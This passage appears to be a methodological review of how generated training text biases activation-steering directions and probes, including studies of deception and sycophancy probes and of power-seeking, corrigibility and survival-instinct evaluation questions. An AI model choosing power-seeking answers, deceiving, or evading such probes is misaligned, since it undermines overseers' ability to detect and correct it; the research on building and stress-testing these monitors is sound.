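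The table combines their comparison of generators with the scores that they report for other methods on the same model:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, their upper bound | 9.61 |
| Steering, prompts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |
| Two best rival methods without fine-tuning | 9.43 |
| Steering, prompts by Qwen2.5-7B | 9.28 |
| Steering, prompts by Qwen2.5-3B | 9.05 |
| Steering, prompts by Qwen2.5-1B | 8.93 |
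| Prompting with a single adjective | 8.39 |
| An earlier steering method | 8.20 |

The scores for Feng and colleagues' method fall steadily as the generator gets smaller. Replacing Claude with Qwen2.5-7B lowers the score by 0.32 points, almost twice the 0.17-point lead over the best competing methods that they call significant. With any of the Qwen models as generator, their method would have placed behind those competing methods. Feng and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't depend on a particular generator, which is fair in the sense that even a tiny model's prompts beat the two simpler methods that scored lowest.

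It's hard to say whether 0.32 is a large loss. The comparison doesn't include Llama's score without steering, so the share of the steering effect that disappeared is unknown. Feng and colleagues also don't report repeated runs with the same generator. Three of the four generators come from one family, so the test mostly compares generators of different sizes.

The results of the two studies are compatible, partly because Apertus and Gemma wrote every word that the subject models read, while Feng and colleagues' generators wrote only the system prompts. The wording habits of those generators were therefore much less likely to affect the directions.

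The outcomes also differ in sensitivity. A benchmark average close to the fine-tuned model's score barely distinguishes one good direction from another, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues' results show that directions can differ a great deal and still steer. Feng and colleagues did not compare the directions, so the four generators may have produced quite different ones. The ranking of emotions along the second axis can change much more easily. Van der Ben and colleagues' study would also have looked reassuring if they had reported only the peaks for valence.

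A third experiment did compare directions, and the agreement was fairly high. In *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026) steer models to tailor explanations to a particular group, such as philosophers or game developers. A language model reads answers that members of the group posted on Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer forums, and lists attributes of the writers, such as including code snippets. Each important attribute becomes a sentence like "You include code snippets", paired with its negation. The group's direction is a weighted sum of the differences in activations between the two sentences in each pair.

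When Fichtel and colleagues replaced Qwen with Llama or Ministral as the model that lists the attributes, the new directions had cosines above 0.8 with the originals, and up to 0.96. People wrote the underlying answers, which limits how much the choice of model can matter. The sentence template may also inflate the agreement, because every pair contrasts a statement with its negation, so the effect of the word "not" probably enters every direction, whatever the attributes are. The cosine between directions for two unrelated groups would be a useful baseline.

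### Claude's stories in a Gemma model

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, kept the generator and changed the subject model, the reverse of a generator swap. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories with the original prompt, emotions and topics, and used the base model Gemma-2-27b as the subject model. He also kept every setting Anthropic had disclosed, since differences in implementation alone can make emotion studies disagree almost completely.

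Much of the geometry matched. The first axis accounted for 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in Claude. It correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude, and the second axis correlated with arousal ratings at 0.67, compared with 0.66. These correlations use only the 45 emotions that have older human ratings, so the differences between the models could easily be due to chance.

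Hollowell nonetheless does not count arousal as replicated, because it matched the second axis only in the later layers and with the full list of emotions. When he repeated the analysis with random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal no longer matched the second axis in two out of three. At layer 26, the second axis alone had a correlation of 0.41 with arousal, but the second and third axes together reached 0.71.

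This suggests another reading of van der Ben and colleagues' result. They looked for arousal only on the second axis, so with Apertus's stories it may have moved to the third instead of disappearing. In that case, the generator would still have changed the geometry, but the directions might separate calm emotions from agitated ones equally well. Predicting the arousal ratings from several axes at once would help distinguish these possibilities.

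Of the three generators, Claude had the highest arousal correlation, at 0.67, but this may not be because Claude wrote the stories. Hollowell used 1,200 stories per emotion instead of nine and a much larger subject model, and either difference could explain the gap. The source of the human ratings probably doesn't explain it, because his correlation was still 0.64 with a lexicon that covers 161 of the emotions.

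Every direction comes from Claude's stories, so Hollowell says only that the geometry shows how Gemma represents emotion as Claude renders it in fiction. Keeping the generator fixed makes the comparison between subject models fair, but it also gives both models text with the same habits, so some of the match between Claude and Gemma could come from the stories.

To measure how much the words alone contribute, he averaged Gemma's input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, over the same stories. The first axis already had a valence correlation of 0.48, and the similarities between emotions were close to those at layer 31 (0.88, where 1 is identical). This fits Barenholtz's finding that averaged word vectors recover much of the emotion in such stories. Arousal is the exception, with a correlation of only 0.18 in the embeddings, so Gemma's layers must contribute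 more to it.

Hollowell also checked documents from outside the set. Emotions with similar directions tended to respond to the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two kinds of similarity. This is a weak test of Claude's influence, because two directions with high cosine similarity will give similar scores on almost any text. He lists repeating the whole design with another generator, or with stories written by people, as an open problem.

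### A style that both generators share

Even if a second generator reproduced the geometry exactly, both sets could contain the same artifact. Take the invented fear direction from earlier, with a concept shift of 1.0 and a style part of 0.75 from white knuckles. Suppose that two generators share this habit and that each also adds a shift of 0.3 from a habit of its own, at right angles to everything else:

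v_A = c + 0.75·u + 0.3·w_A

v_B = c + 0.75·u + 0.3·w_B

Here c is the concept's shift, and u, w_A and w_B are vectors of length 1 for the shared habit and the two private ones. The cosine between the two directions is (1 + 0.75²) / (1 + 0.75² + 0.3²), or about 0.95, but each direction has a cosine of only 0.78 with the concept. Averaging the two directions raises this to 0.79, and averaging over more generators with the same shared habit cannot raise it above 0.80.

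Different models probably share some habits, since they often give similar answers to the same request. One such habit may be the reliance on bodily signs of emotion that Russell and colleagues measured across five models. Checkervarty found that the choice of generator accounted for only a small share of the variation in probe performance. This could mean either that generators add little style of their own or that they add similar styles.

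Two sets can also agree because they share a prompt. A swap test gives both generators the same prompt, so it can't detect artifacts that the prompt causes. If the prompt bans the names of emotions, both generators will have to convey surprise in other ways, and the slack jaws may well appear in both sets.

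## Tests on human-written and naturally occurring text

Researchers can use human-written text to find patterns that several generators share. They can compute a second direction from human-written contrastive pairs and compare it with the direction from generated pairs. They can also apply the direction from generated text to text from other sources, such as real chatbot conversations or medical notes.

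Comparing directions is more informative because people can write pairs on the same topics and in the same format, so that little changes except the author. This requires writing new pairs, which hardly anyone has done for this purpose. Testing on outside text is easier and more common, but such text usually differs from the stimulus set in topic, length and layout as well as in author, so a lower score has several possible explanations.

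### Power-seeking questions by people and by models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) provides suitable material for comparing directions. Its Advanced AI Risk dataset has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as seeking wealth or coordinating with other AIs. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked. One question asks whether the AI will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human review. The AI can answer that human input is crucial or that this should start today.

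*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a post from a 2024 research training programme, compares human-written questions with model-written ones. If both groups measured the same tendency, a model should choose the risky answer about equally often in each. On average, the rates differed by 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and by 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

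The post also reports that a linear boundary separated the embeddings of the two groups of power-seeking questions almost perfectly (99%), although people found it hard to tell who had written a given question. A language model's comparison of samples from both groups suggested differences in formality, readability, real-world context and topic.

Topic probably explains much of this. Common themes in the human-written questions included the US presidency, powerful people and the supervision of others. When a newer model wrote questions on these themes, the separability fell to 70% and the gap in answers shrank to 2 or 3 points. The gap shrank this much only when the prompts included these themes. But the model and the rest of the prompt had also changed, so the themes may not account for all of the improvement.

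The human-written questions are not a reliable standard either, since both groups contained faults such as missing answer options and wrong answer keys. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, scored the model-written questions 8.1 out of 10 for quality on average and the human-written ones 7.2.

This doesn't show that the two groups would produce different directions. A direction is computed from how the model's activations differ between the two answers, whereas the share of power-seeking answers depends on which answer the model picks. In the usual recipe, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) follows, both sides of a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, so the question's style largely cancels out. A difference between the two options could still enter the direction, for example if the generator always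 makes the risky option sound more enthusiastic.

Researchers already compute directions from both human-written and model-written questions, but not in a way that isolates the effect of who wrote them. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* takes most of its data from the human-written questions, including 290 on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and 903 on survival instinct. Its hallucination questions come from GPT-4, as do those in *REAL* (2025). If steering worked better for hallucination than for corrigibility, the difference could be due to either who wrote the questions or which behaviour they test.

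Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 datasets, most of them model-written. They found that how well steering worked depended mainly on the dataset, since the same datasets tended to work well in both models they used. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering, and they name small or low-quality datasets as one possible reason. Repeating the test with human-written questions about the same behaviours would help show whether the model-written questions caused the weak response.

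There seems to be no published comparison of directions from the human-written and model-written versions of these questions. Making one would take little work, because the questions are public and Braun's results suggest that 100 to 150 pairs are enough for a fairly stable direction. Close agreement would be reassuring for multiple-choice sets, but less so for stories, where the activations come from the generator's own prose.

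### Human sentences and their machine-made copies

There is better evidence that a model's activations depend on who wrote a text, even when the content stays the same. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) took sentences written by people in 11 languages and used a small translation model to translate them into another language and back. They call the difference between the mean activations for the originals and the back-translated copies a quality direction.

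They also trained linear probes to tell originals from copies. Accuracy was above chance (50%) from the first layer onwards and peaked at about 75% in Gemma-2-9B, 76% in Gemma-2-27B and 77% in Llama-3.1-70B. Topic can explain little of this, because each copy has roughly the same meaning as its original.

An accuracy of 77% on single texts is high enough to matter, because averaging over hundreds of texts removes most of the noise but keeps the shift between the two kinds of author.

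The shift also affects what models write. Cegin and colleagues steered four models along the quality direction while the models wrote training examples for text classifiers. Steering in an early layer raised the classifiers' F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, out of 100) by an average of 2.3 to 4.6 points over unsteered prompting. These gains are somewhat inflated because the team chose the best steering strength for each case on validation data. With one strength per layer, 80% of cases improved, down from 98%.

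What the quality direction contains is less clear. In both Llama models, its cosine with the direction for the language itself was close to 1 for Amharic, Hebrew and Maltese and close to −1 for the other eight languages. Cegin and colleagues conclude that quality is generally not tied to a specific language. But two directions with different meanings rarely align so closely, and text length could be the reason. Llama models tend to have extremely large activations at the first token. If the averages include that token, it has more weight in shorter texts, so any two groups of texts with different lengths will differ mainly along the same line. A translation model that drops a few words could create a large enough difference in length to cause this alignment.

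The contrast also differs from that in a typical stimulus set. The copies come from a translation model, whose errors may not resemble the patterns in stories written by a chatbot, and many of the human sentences are themselves professional translations.

In *SV-Detect*, Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026) computed directions between human-written and chatbot-generated text at every layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B, then combined the resulting scores in a small classifier. For one benchmark, they trained on 500 human-written texts and versions of those texts that GPT-3.5-Turbo had polished, so the topics were again largely the same. The classifier trained on this data distinguished human-written from fully generated text with an AUROC of 0.98.

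They also used another benchmark to test whether generators share a style, training the classifier on text from one of four models (GPT-3.5, Claude, PaLM-2 or Llama-2) and testing it on text from the others. The average F1 score was above 92 for every target model. These generators are old, but the result supports the suspicion that swapping generators can fail to reveal a large artifact that both share.

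Some of this shared style is vocabulary. When Vishnyakov and Gaintseva translated the directions back into tokens, all four models they used to read the texts produced "endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing" on the generated side. But a classifier that counted only surface features like these had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91, and the full method beat it by 13 to 24 points. A researcher who checks a set only for suspicious words will therefore miss part of the difference.

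The differences of means transferred badly. When the classifier used them on a new kind of text, such as reviews instead of scientific abstracts, the worst results were often close to chance, while directions from trained probes transferred much better. This may be because the average shift between human and generated text varies with the kind of text. Alternatively, the shift may be similar everywhere, but differences in topic obscure it when a method only compares averages. If the shift does vary, a concept direction could contain fairly little generator style for stories but a lot for emails.

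These studies deliberately contrast human text with machine text. A stimulus set does the same if researchers use generated examples of a behaviour as positives and ordinary human conversations as negatives. This is a tempting shortcut when natural examples of the behaviour are rare.

### From GPT-4o's messages to real conversations

Tests on outside text have gone quite well for at least one concept. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training examples. It first generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, involving the same kind of people and subject. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, while another teacher's students lose interest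 in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, keeping the two messages as similar as possible.

McKenzie and colleagues varied the messages by language (English, French, German or Hindi), length (about 20 to 200 words), tone (casual, polite, angry or vulnerable) and form, such as a question or a third-person statement. To check whether the probe relied on any of these, they trained it on one variety, for example only angry messages, and tested it on another. None of the four made a significant difference to its accuracy. This is a good check for those four features, but GPT-4o wrote every variety, so the check can't detect a feature of GPT-4o's writing that all of them share.

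The main probe, which used activations from Llama-3.3-70B, had an AUROC above 0.99 on new messages written by GPT-4o. Its average AUROC was 0.916 on six outside datasets, with 0.95 on conversations between people and an AI assistant. Those six datasets differ from the training messages in many ways. In the table, vocabulary difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between word frequencies, which is 0 if the frequencies are identical. The last two columns show how often human annotators agreed with one another and with GPT-4o's labels.

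| Test set | Mean length (tokens) | Vocabulary difference | Annotators with one another | Annotators with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New GPT-4o messages | 99 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Conversations with an assistant | 276 | 1.77 | 80% | 89% |
| Medical reports | 785 | 1.76 | 85% | 93% |
| Doctor–patient dialogues | 328 | 2.50 | 78% | 84% |
| Tool use (model-written) | 804 | 2.11 | 79% | 87% |
| Social media posts on mental health | 170 | 1.81 | 85% | 92% |
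| Prompts meant to elicit harm | 23 | 0.82 | 58% | 75% |

Language models wrote the tool-use conversations, yet the vocabulary of these conversations differs more from that of GPT-4o's messages than the vocabulary of four of the five other outside sets does. Subject and layout therefore affect word frequencies at least as much as whether a human or a model wrote the text. The fall from 0.99 to 0.916 reflects the combined effect of changes in subject, layout and authorship.

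The probe's scores are lower partly because these test sets are harder. McKenzie and colleagues also prompted Llama-3.3-70B to judge the conversations directly, without training it on any of GPT-4o's examples. Its average AUROC was 0.929 in one comparison and 0.970 in another. The probe scored only 0.01 to 0.05 lower.

Training the probe further on as few as 32 examples from the same sources as the test sets raised its score, and with more examples it overtook the prompted model. Those examples introduced the topics, the layout and the human writing style all at once, so the improvement doesn't show which of these the probe's earlier training had lacked.

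A few errors seem to come from GPT-4o's wording. The probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after McKenzie and colleagues removed the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was serious. "Emergency" was among the words that best identified GPT-4o's high-stakes messages, and "minor" among those for the low-stakes ones. Still, a classifier that used only word statistics did much worse than the probe on the outside sets, so most of the probe's success must come from something else.

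Other errors have more to do with topics missing from the training set. The probe did worse than almost every alternative on the mental health posts. These posts are short, single messages like the training examples, but the training set did not cover psychological harm. In the tool-use conversations, the probe missed cases where the stakes depended on the setting, such as a routine request for a share price at a firm that trades on the answer.

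The outside sets are also not fully independent of GPT-4o, which labelled the test conversations as well as the training messages. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may simply reproduce GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. They compared the labels with their own judgments on 20 samples from each dataset and agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time, more often than with one another (78%). This supports the labels, but they had already removed the cases that GPT-4o rated ambiguous, so the AUROC measures performance on relatively clear examples.

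High stakes may also be an easy concept to transfer. The 0.916 is no reason to expect similar results for more varied concepts, such as failure to follow instructions, where Checkervarty's probes transferred much less well.

### The same data in a smaller model

A later study had much less success with the same data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five types of probe on 3,000 of GPT-4o's messages, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the subject model. The probes had AUROCs between 0.885 and 0.996 on new messages by GPT-4o. On the conversations with an assistant, every probe's AUROC was 0.20 to 0.28 lower, and the highest was only 0.774.

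Before training, Bajwa and Poesio removed the template tokens, which mark the start and end of each chat turn. They regarded these tokens as dilution because the tokens made up 53% of an average training example and were the same for high and low stakes.

Template tokens, like a stock opening phrase, can cause a direction to partly encode text length. In one pair from McKenzie and colleagues, the low-stakes message has 19 content tokens and the high-stakes message has 24, each with 31 template tokens. The template therefore makes up 62% of the low-stakes average and 56% of the high-stakes average, and subtracting one from the other leaves about 6% of the template's activation. Over a whole set, this cancels if both sides are equally long on average, which McKenzie and colleagues tried to ensure. The template makes up a smaller share of real conversations with longer turns, so a detection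 threshold set on short messages may not suit them.

Removing these tokens may discard useful information. The ones that follow a message can carry information about everything before them, because the model has already processed the message by that point. Their removal could be one reason for the low scores.

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the smaller subject model explains the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. McKenzie and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, and it averaged 0.887 over the six outside sets. If it had scored only 0.755 on the conversations with an assistant, as Bajwa and Poesio's version of the same type of probe did, it would have had to average 0.913 on the other five. That is possible but unlikely, since these conversations were among the easier sets for the 70B model. The studies also used different amounts of training data, different layers and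 different treatments of the template, so these choices can matter as much as the generated set itself.

The performance of Bajwa and Poesio's probes for two other behaviours, deception and sycophancy, depended heavily on the format of the test data. The deception probes were trained on an assistant stating facts under an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and they were nearly perfect on that material. On a test set in which, again, only the instructions determined whether an answer was deceptive, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.992, but on role-playing scenarios in which the answer itself was honest or deceptive, the best reached only 0.706. The best sycophancy probe fell only from 0.976 to 0.879 when the topic changed to arithmetic but the sentence pattern stayed the same.

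Scores can therefore drop sharply when the format or the form of the behaviour changes, regardless of who wrote the text. This makes it hard to attribute the poor scores on real conversations to GPT-4o having written the training set.

### Separating the author from the topic

To separate the two effects, researchers need text in which the author changes and the topic does not, and text in which the topic changes and the author does not. Suppose that a direction comes from generated text about workplaces and has these AUROCs (the numbers are invented):

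| | Workplaces | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| New text by the generator | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Text by people | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Changing the author lowers performance by 0.03 or 0.04, and changing the topic lowers it by 0.10 or 0.11. A researcher who tested only on human-written text about hospitals would see a drop of 0.14, most of which would also occur on a new set about hospitals from the same generator. Without that comparison, the researcher might conclude that generated text makes poor training data.

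McKenzie and colleagues' tests fill only part of such a table. They cover GPT-4o's text on the original topics, model-written text on a different subject (the tool-use conversations) and natural text on other subjects. They lack human-written messages on the original topics, which would best isolate the effect of the author. Their two-step method makes this gap fairly easy to fill, because people could write messages for the situations GPT-4o invented.

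A cheaper option is to start with human text and have the generator rewrite it. Cegin and colleagues' back-translations and the polished texts in Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's training data are pairs of this kind. With a concept direction v, a researcher can compute

Δ = average of v · (activation on the rewritten text − activation on the original)

and compare it with the gap between human-written positives and negatives along v. If the gap is 10 and Δ is 0.5, the author hardly matters to a detector. If Δ is 5, a rewritten negative scores on average as high as a point midway between the human negatives and positives, so a threshold that suits one author will fail for the other.

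It helps to compute Δ separately for positives and negatives. If both shift equally, only the threshold needs to move. If the positives rise more than the negatives, the generator may be exaggerating the concept. People would need to check whether the rewriting changed the concept itself, because Δ would include that change. For example, a model that polishes a rude email will probably make it more polite.

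### What a fair human set needs

In a comparison of directions, human writers should get the same brief as the generator, with the same list of topics, the same rule on whether they may name the concept, and the same length limits. Otherwise, the comparison may repeat the problem with the power-seeking questions, where people often wrote about the presidency and the model did not. Lengths should match between the two sides of each pair and between human and model authors.

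Naturally occurring text is less suitable for computing a direction, because few real texts come in pairs and concepts often correlate with topics. If most of the angry comments are about politics and most of the calm ones are about gardening, the direction for anger will also encode politics. Such text is more useful for testing a direction, as long as the positives and negatives in the test cover the same topics.

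The researchers also have to know who wrote each text, which can be difficult. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes the roughly 24,500 questions from Perez and colleagues' release as automatically generated, although people wrote about a third of them. The real conversations in McKenzie and colleagues' tests include an AI assistant's replies, so a language model wrote part of that text. Paid writers may use a chatbot unless someone supervises them. Text from before ChatGPT avoids this problem, but it may differ from current writing in age and typography.

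A single human writer's habits can distort a set just as a single generator's can. The earlier formula for effective sample size applies here, with writers in place of scenarios. If 10 people write 20 pairs each and the differences within one person's pairs have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 pairs are equivalent to 200/6.7, or about 30 independent ones. With 50 writers and four pairs each, they would be equivalent to about 105. Recording who wrote each pair also lets researchers recompute the direction without one writer's pairs and measure how much it changes.

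A human set also needs the same vocabulary baseline as a generated one, since Barenholtz's word vectors worked on human-written Reddit comments too.

The labels should also come from people, preferably several who did not write the texts, and the set should keep examples they disagree on. Removing such examples, as McKenzie and colleagues did with cases GPT-4o labeled ambiguous, makes any detector look better than it would be in use.

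Small human-written test sets give imprecise results. McKenzie and colleagues' test set of doctor–patient dialogues has only 86 examples. With 43 on each side, an AUROC of 0.90 has a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.07, which is larger than the loss from a change of author in the table of invented results above. With 500 on each side, the margin would be about 0.02. Scoring each original and its rewritten version as a pair would require fewer texts, because differences in topic cancel out in Δ.

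## Filtering, balancing and correcting a generated set

Few teams will pay fifty people to write contrastive pairs, so most will keep a generated set and try to repair it. They can change the prompts, the finished texts, or the direction computed from those texts. Most published tests of these repairs used classifiers or trained probes, so their benefit for a difference of means often has to be inferred.

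### Prompts that fix everything except the concept

A prompt that names only the concept leaves topic, length, tone and intensity to the generator, so these may differ between the two sides. In *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) compared simple and detailed prompts for having GPT-3.5 write training texts for topic classifiers. For news, the simple prompt specified only the article's topic. The detailed prompt also specified a subtopic, length range, writing style and location, which they drew at random from lists for each request. ChatGPT suggested the list entries, and people picked the best ones.

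The table compares the resulting texts with real ones. Similarity is the average cosine between embeddings of texts on the same topic, and accuracy is the share of real test texts that a classifier labels correctly.

| | Similarity, simple prompt | Similarity, detailed prompt | Similarity, real text | Accuracy, simple prompt | Accuracy, detailed prompt | Accuracy, real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
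| News | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 75% | 81% | 84% |
| Product reviews | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 57% | 66% | 82% |
| Reddit posts | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 53% | 63% | 84% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 43% | 49% | 68% |

A thousand news articles cost $1.05 to generate with the detailed prompt and $0.76 with the simple one. But articles from the detailed prompt matched or beat the simple prompt's full set with 5% of the budget. Raising the sampling temperature for the simple prompt did not help significantly.

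A generator can also create an imbalance that nobody asked for, as it did in the news articles. With the simple prompt, about 68% of all articles were set in North America. Among the articles about tennis, however, Oceania was more common than North America, while the opposite was true of the real articles. A direction for "tennis" computed from such texts would probably also partly represent Australia.

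In a contrastive set, both texts of a pair should use the same randomly drawn combination of attributes. Yu and colleagues drew the attributes separately for each text, which leaves chance imbalances between the two sides. With five equally likely tones and 100 texts per side, the share of any one tone would typically differ between the sides by about 6 percentage points. Using one combination for both texts removes this difference, provided that the generated texts have the requested attributes. The combinations should still vary from pair to pair, because accuracy usually fell when Yu and colleagues held one attribute constant throughout a set.

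Some attribute values also express the concept. For a set about fear, "anxious" would be a bad choice of tone, because it would put fear into the calm text. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem with subtopics that fitted several topics. They had ChatGPT check each subtopic against the five most similar topics and removed the ambiguous subtopics, which raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.4 points.

Intensity needs separate treatment because it is part of the concept. A prompt could ask for slight unease in a third of the positives, plain fear in another third and terror in the rest, with ordinary calm in the negatives instead of conspicuous serenity. This should reduce caricature, but Yu and colleagues were classifying topics, so their results offer little evidence either way.

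Recording which kind of situation each text belongs to also helps, because Checkervarty's test of transfer between kinds can then be run without outside text. Checkervarty also tried prompts tailored to one test set, prompts that a language model wrote from samples, and adversarial red-teaming. These changed how well the probes did, but not which concepts needed the most data.

### Getting less typical situations

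Researchers often have a generator write the list of situations too, and it tends to offer the most typical ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this partly to the human ratings that developers use in training. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model assigned it a higher probability. According to their analysis, training on such ratings sharpens the base model's distribution. Among equally good answers,

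π*(y) ∝ π(y)^γ, with γ > 1

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y in the base model and π*(y) is its probability after training. If γ is 2, a setting that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely.

One remedy for low diversity is to ask the model for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. The prompt can also restrict the request to answers with a probability below 10%.

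Some of that gain probably comes from having the model write several answers in one reply, where it can avoid repeating itself. Zhang and colleagues report that their method also beats a plain request for a list, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds no consistent advantage. It compares the two on simple questions, with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o. Asking for probabilities raised coverage of the answers from 76% to 78% with one prompt format but lowered it from 93% to 87% with another.

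Either kind of request is safer when used to choose situations than when used to write the two sides separately. If the generator picked unusual plots for frightened characters and ordinary ones for calm characters, the direction would partly encode how unusual the plot was. Researchers can avoid this by collecting varied situations first and then having the generator write both sides of each one.

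### Removing near-duplicates

Even good prompts produce some repetition, which makes a set worth fewer independent pairs than it contains. Researchers can remove the closest repeats as follows:

1. Compute an embedding of every text and scale it to length 1.
2. Go through the pairs in random order. Compare each positive with the positives already kept, and each negative with the negatives already kept.
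3. If either text has a cosine similarity above the threshold with a text already kept, drop the whole pair. Otherwise keep it.
4. Read a sample of the dropped pairs, and compare the topics, lengths and intensities in the set before and after.

Ordinary deduplication software, which compares every text with every other, could ruin a contrastive set. The two texts in a well-matched pair are near-duplicates by design, so the software would keep one and delete the other.

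The right similarity threshold depends on the embedding model. A threshold of 0.8 would discard a lot of useful variety, because many answers with different ideas exceeded it in Schaeffer and colleagues' test. A higher threshold, perhaps 0.9 or 0.95, is a safer start, and reading pairs just above and below it will show whether it is sensible.

This takes little computation for most sets. A thousand pairs need at most about half a million comparisons per side. Anthropic's 205,200 emotion stories would need 21 billion comparisons if every story were compared with every other, but only 123 million if each were compared only with stories for the same emotion.

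This procedure's main weakness is that it removes repeated wording more readily than repeated ideas. A text about a nurse who freezes in a hospital corridor and one about an accountant who freezes in a car park may have quite different embeddings, because most of the words describe the setting. Rejecting only exact copies is weaker still. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write spam emails and rejected any batch that contained an exact copy, but some of the remaining emails were still highly similar.

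To find repeated ideas, researchers could have a language model give each character's reaction a short label, then limit how many pairs share a label. This requires one more model call per text, and the labels will miss whatever the labelling model fails to notice.

Removing duplicates reduces an imbalance only if the duplicates cause it. Suppose 70 of 100 positives mention white knuckles. If 40 of those 70 are copies of one story, keeping a single copy lowers the share from 70% to 51%. If all 70 stories are different, the share stays at 70%.

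The same comparison should cover the test set, because near-copies of training texts there make a direction look better than it is. Checkervarty looked for such overlap between the generated texts and the evaluation sets and found none.

### Baselines that should fail

Very simple classifiers can easily detect some imbalances. One uses only the number of tokens, another uses word counts, and a third uses averaged word vectors, as in Barenholtz's test. If the two sides differ only in the concept, length should give an AUROC near 0.5. Word counts and word vectors should also give values near 0.5 for a concept that doesn't depend on vocabulary, such as whether a statement is true.

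For an emotion, that standard is too strict, because people also choose different words when they write about fear. A better comparison is the same baseline's score on human-written text. If word vectors reach 0.80 on human stories and 0.95 on generated ones, the generator is probably relying on stock vocabulary.

The design of the set can prevent a probe from succeeding by recognising only the topic. Three of Checkervarty's four test sets for harmful replies give each user message both a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that relies on topic alone scores at chance.

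An AUROC computed over all the texts together can miss a small but consistent difference within pairs. Suppose every polite reply is five words longer than its rude counterpart, while lengths range evenly from 20 to 200 words across scenarios. Length alone then has an AUROC of only about 0.53. The average length difference still affects the extracted direction, so researchers should also compare the texts within each pair.

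Both texts in a pair must go in the same split, either training or test. If an honest answer about Diana Ross is in the training data and the false answer is in the test data, a word-count classifier may learn "Ross" as a sign of honesty and misclassify the false one. Its score can then fall below 0.5 and hide a real imbalance.

A baseline classifier that performs near chance doesn't prove that the set is free of artifacts. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, gave four Gemma 3 models 1,000 factual questions, with one system prompt asking for honest answers and another for deliberately false ones. A classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.56, while probes on the activations scored at least 0.998. These results look like strong evidence of a deception signal beyond vocabulary, but the probes could still be detecting another artifact of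 the set.

In 29% to 41% of cases, the supposedly false answer contained the correct one. In the two models Kumar checked, the probes did equally well on these cases and on successful lies. The probes may therefore detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie. A baseline given only the answers would not reveal this.

When a baseline succeeds, researchers can regenerate the affected texts or balance the existing set. To balance it, they compute the difference of means separately for texts with and without the unwanted feature, then average the two. In the white-knuckles example, each difference equals the concept's shift, so the gesture does not affect the average.

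If white knuckles appear in 70% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, this estimate needs about 38% more texts for the same precision. It also requires someone to identify and label the feature. It fails if the feature appears in every text on one side, because there is nothing to compare those texts with.

### Adding other styles and real examples

Another repair is to add text that varies in style on both sides. Kumar told the models to answer in eight styles, such as that of a pirate or a small child, and found that the probes did much worse than on plain answers. Kumar then added honest and false answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the training data for two models. The table shows the AUROC on the four styles that the new probes had not seen:

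| Unseen style | 4B model, before | 4B model, after | 27B model, before | 27B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

This is a useful gain, mostly on the Shakespearean and sarcastic answers, because the original probes already handled the other two styles well.

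Kumar describes the result for the 27B model as a recovery from 0.485, the average across all eight styles in an earlier test. That comparison overstates the effect of the added styles because the two tests used different layers. The earlier test used layer 27 and the later one used layer 34, where a probe trained without the added styles already averaged about 0.92. Most of the apparent recovery therefore came with the change of layer. Kumar chose the layer again when training with the added styles, so the new text may have helped to find layer 34.

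Adding styles also does not remove the instruction to lie, which accompanies the false answers in every style. More generally, varying the style can only help with artifacts that change with it.

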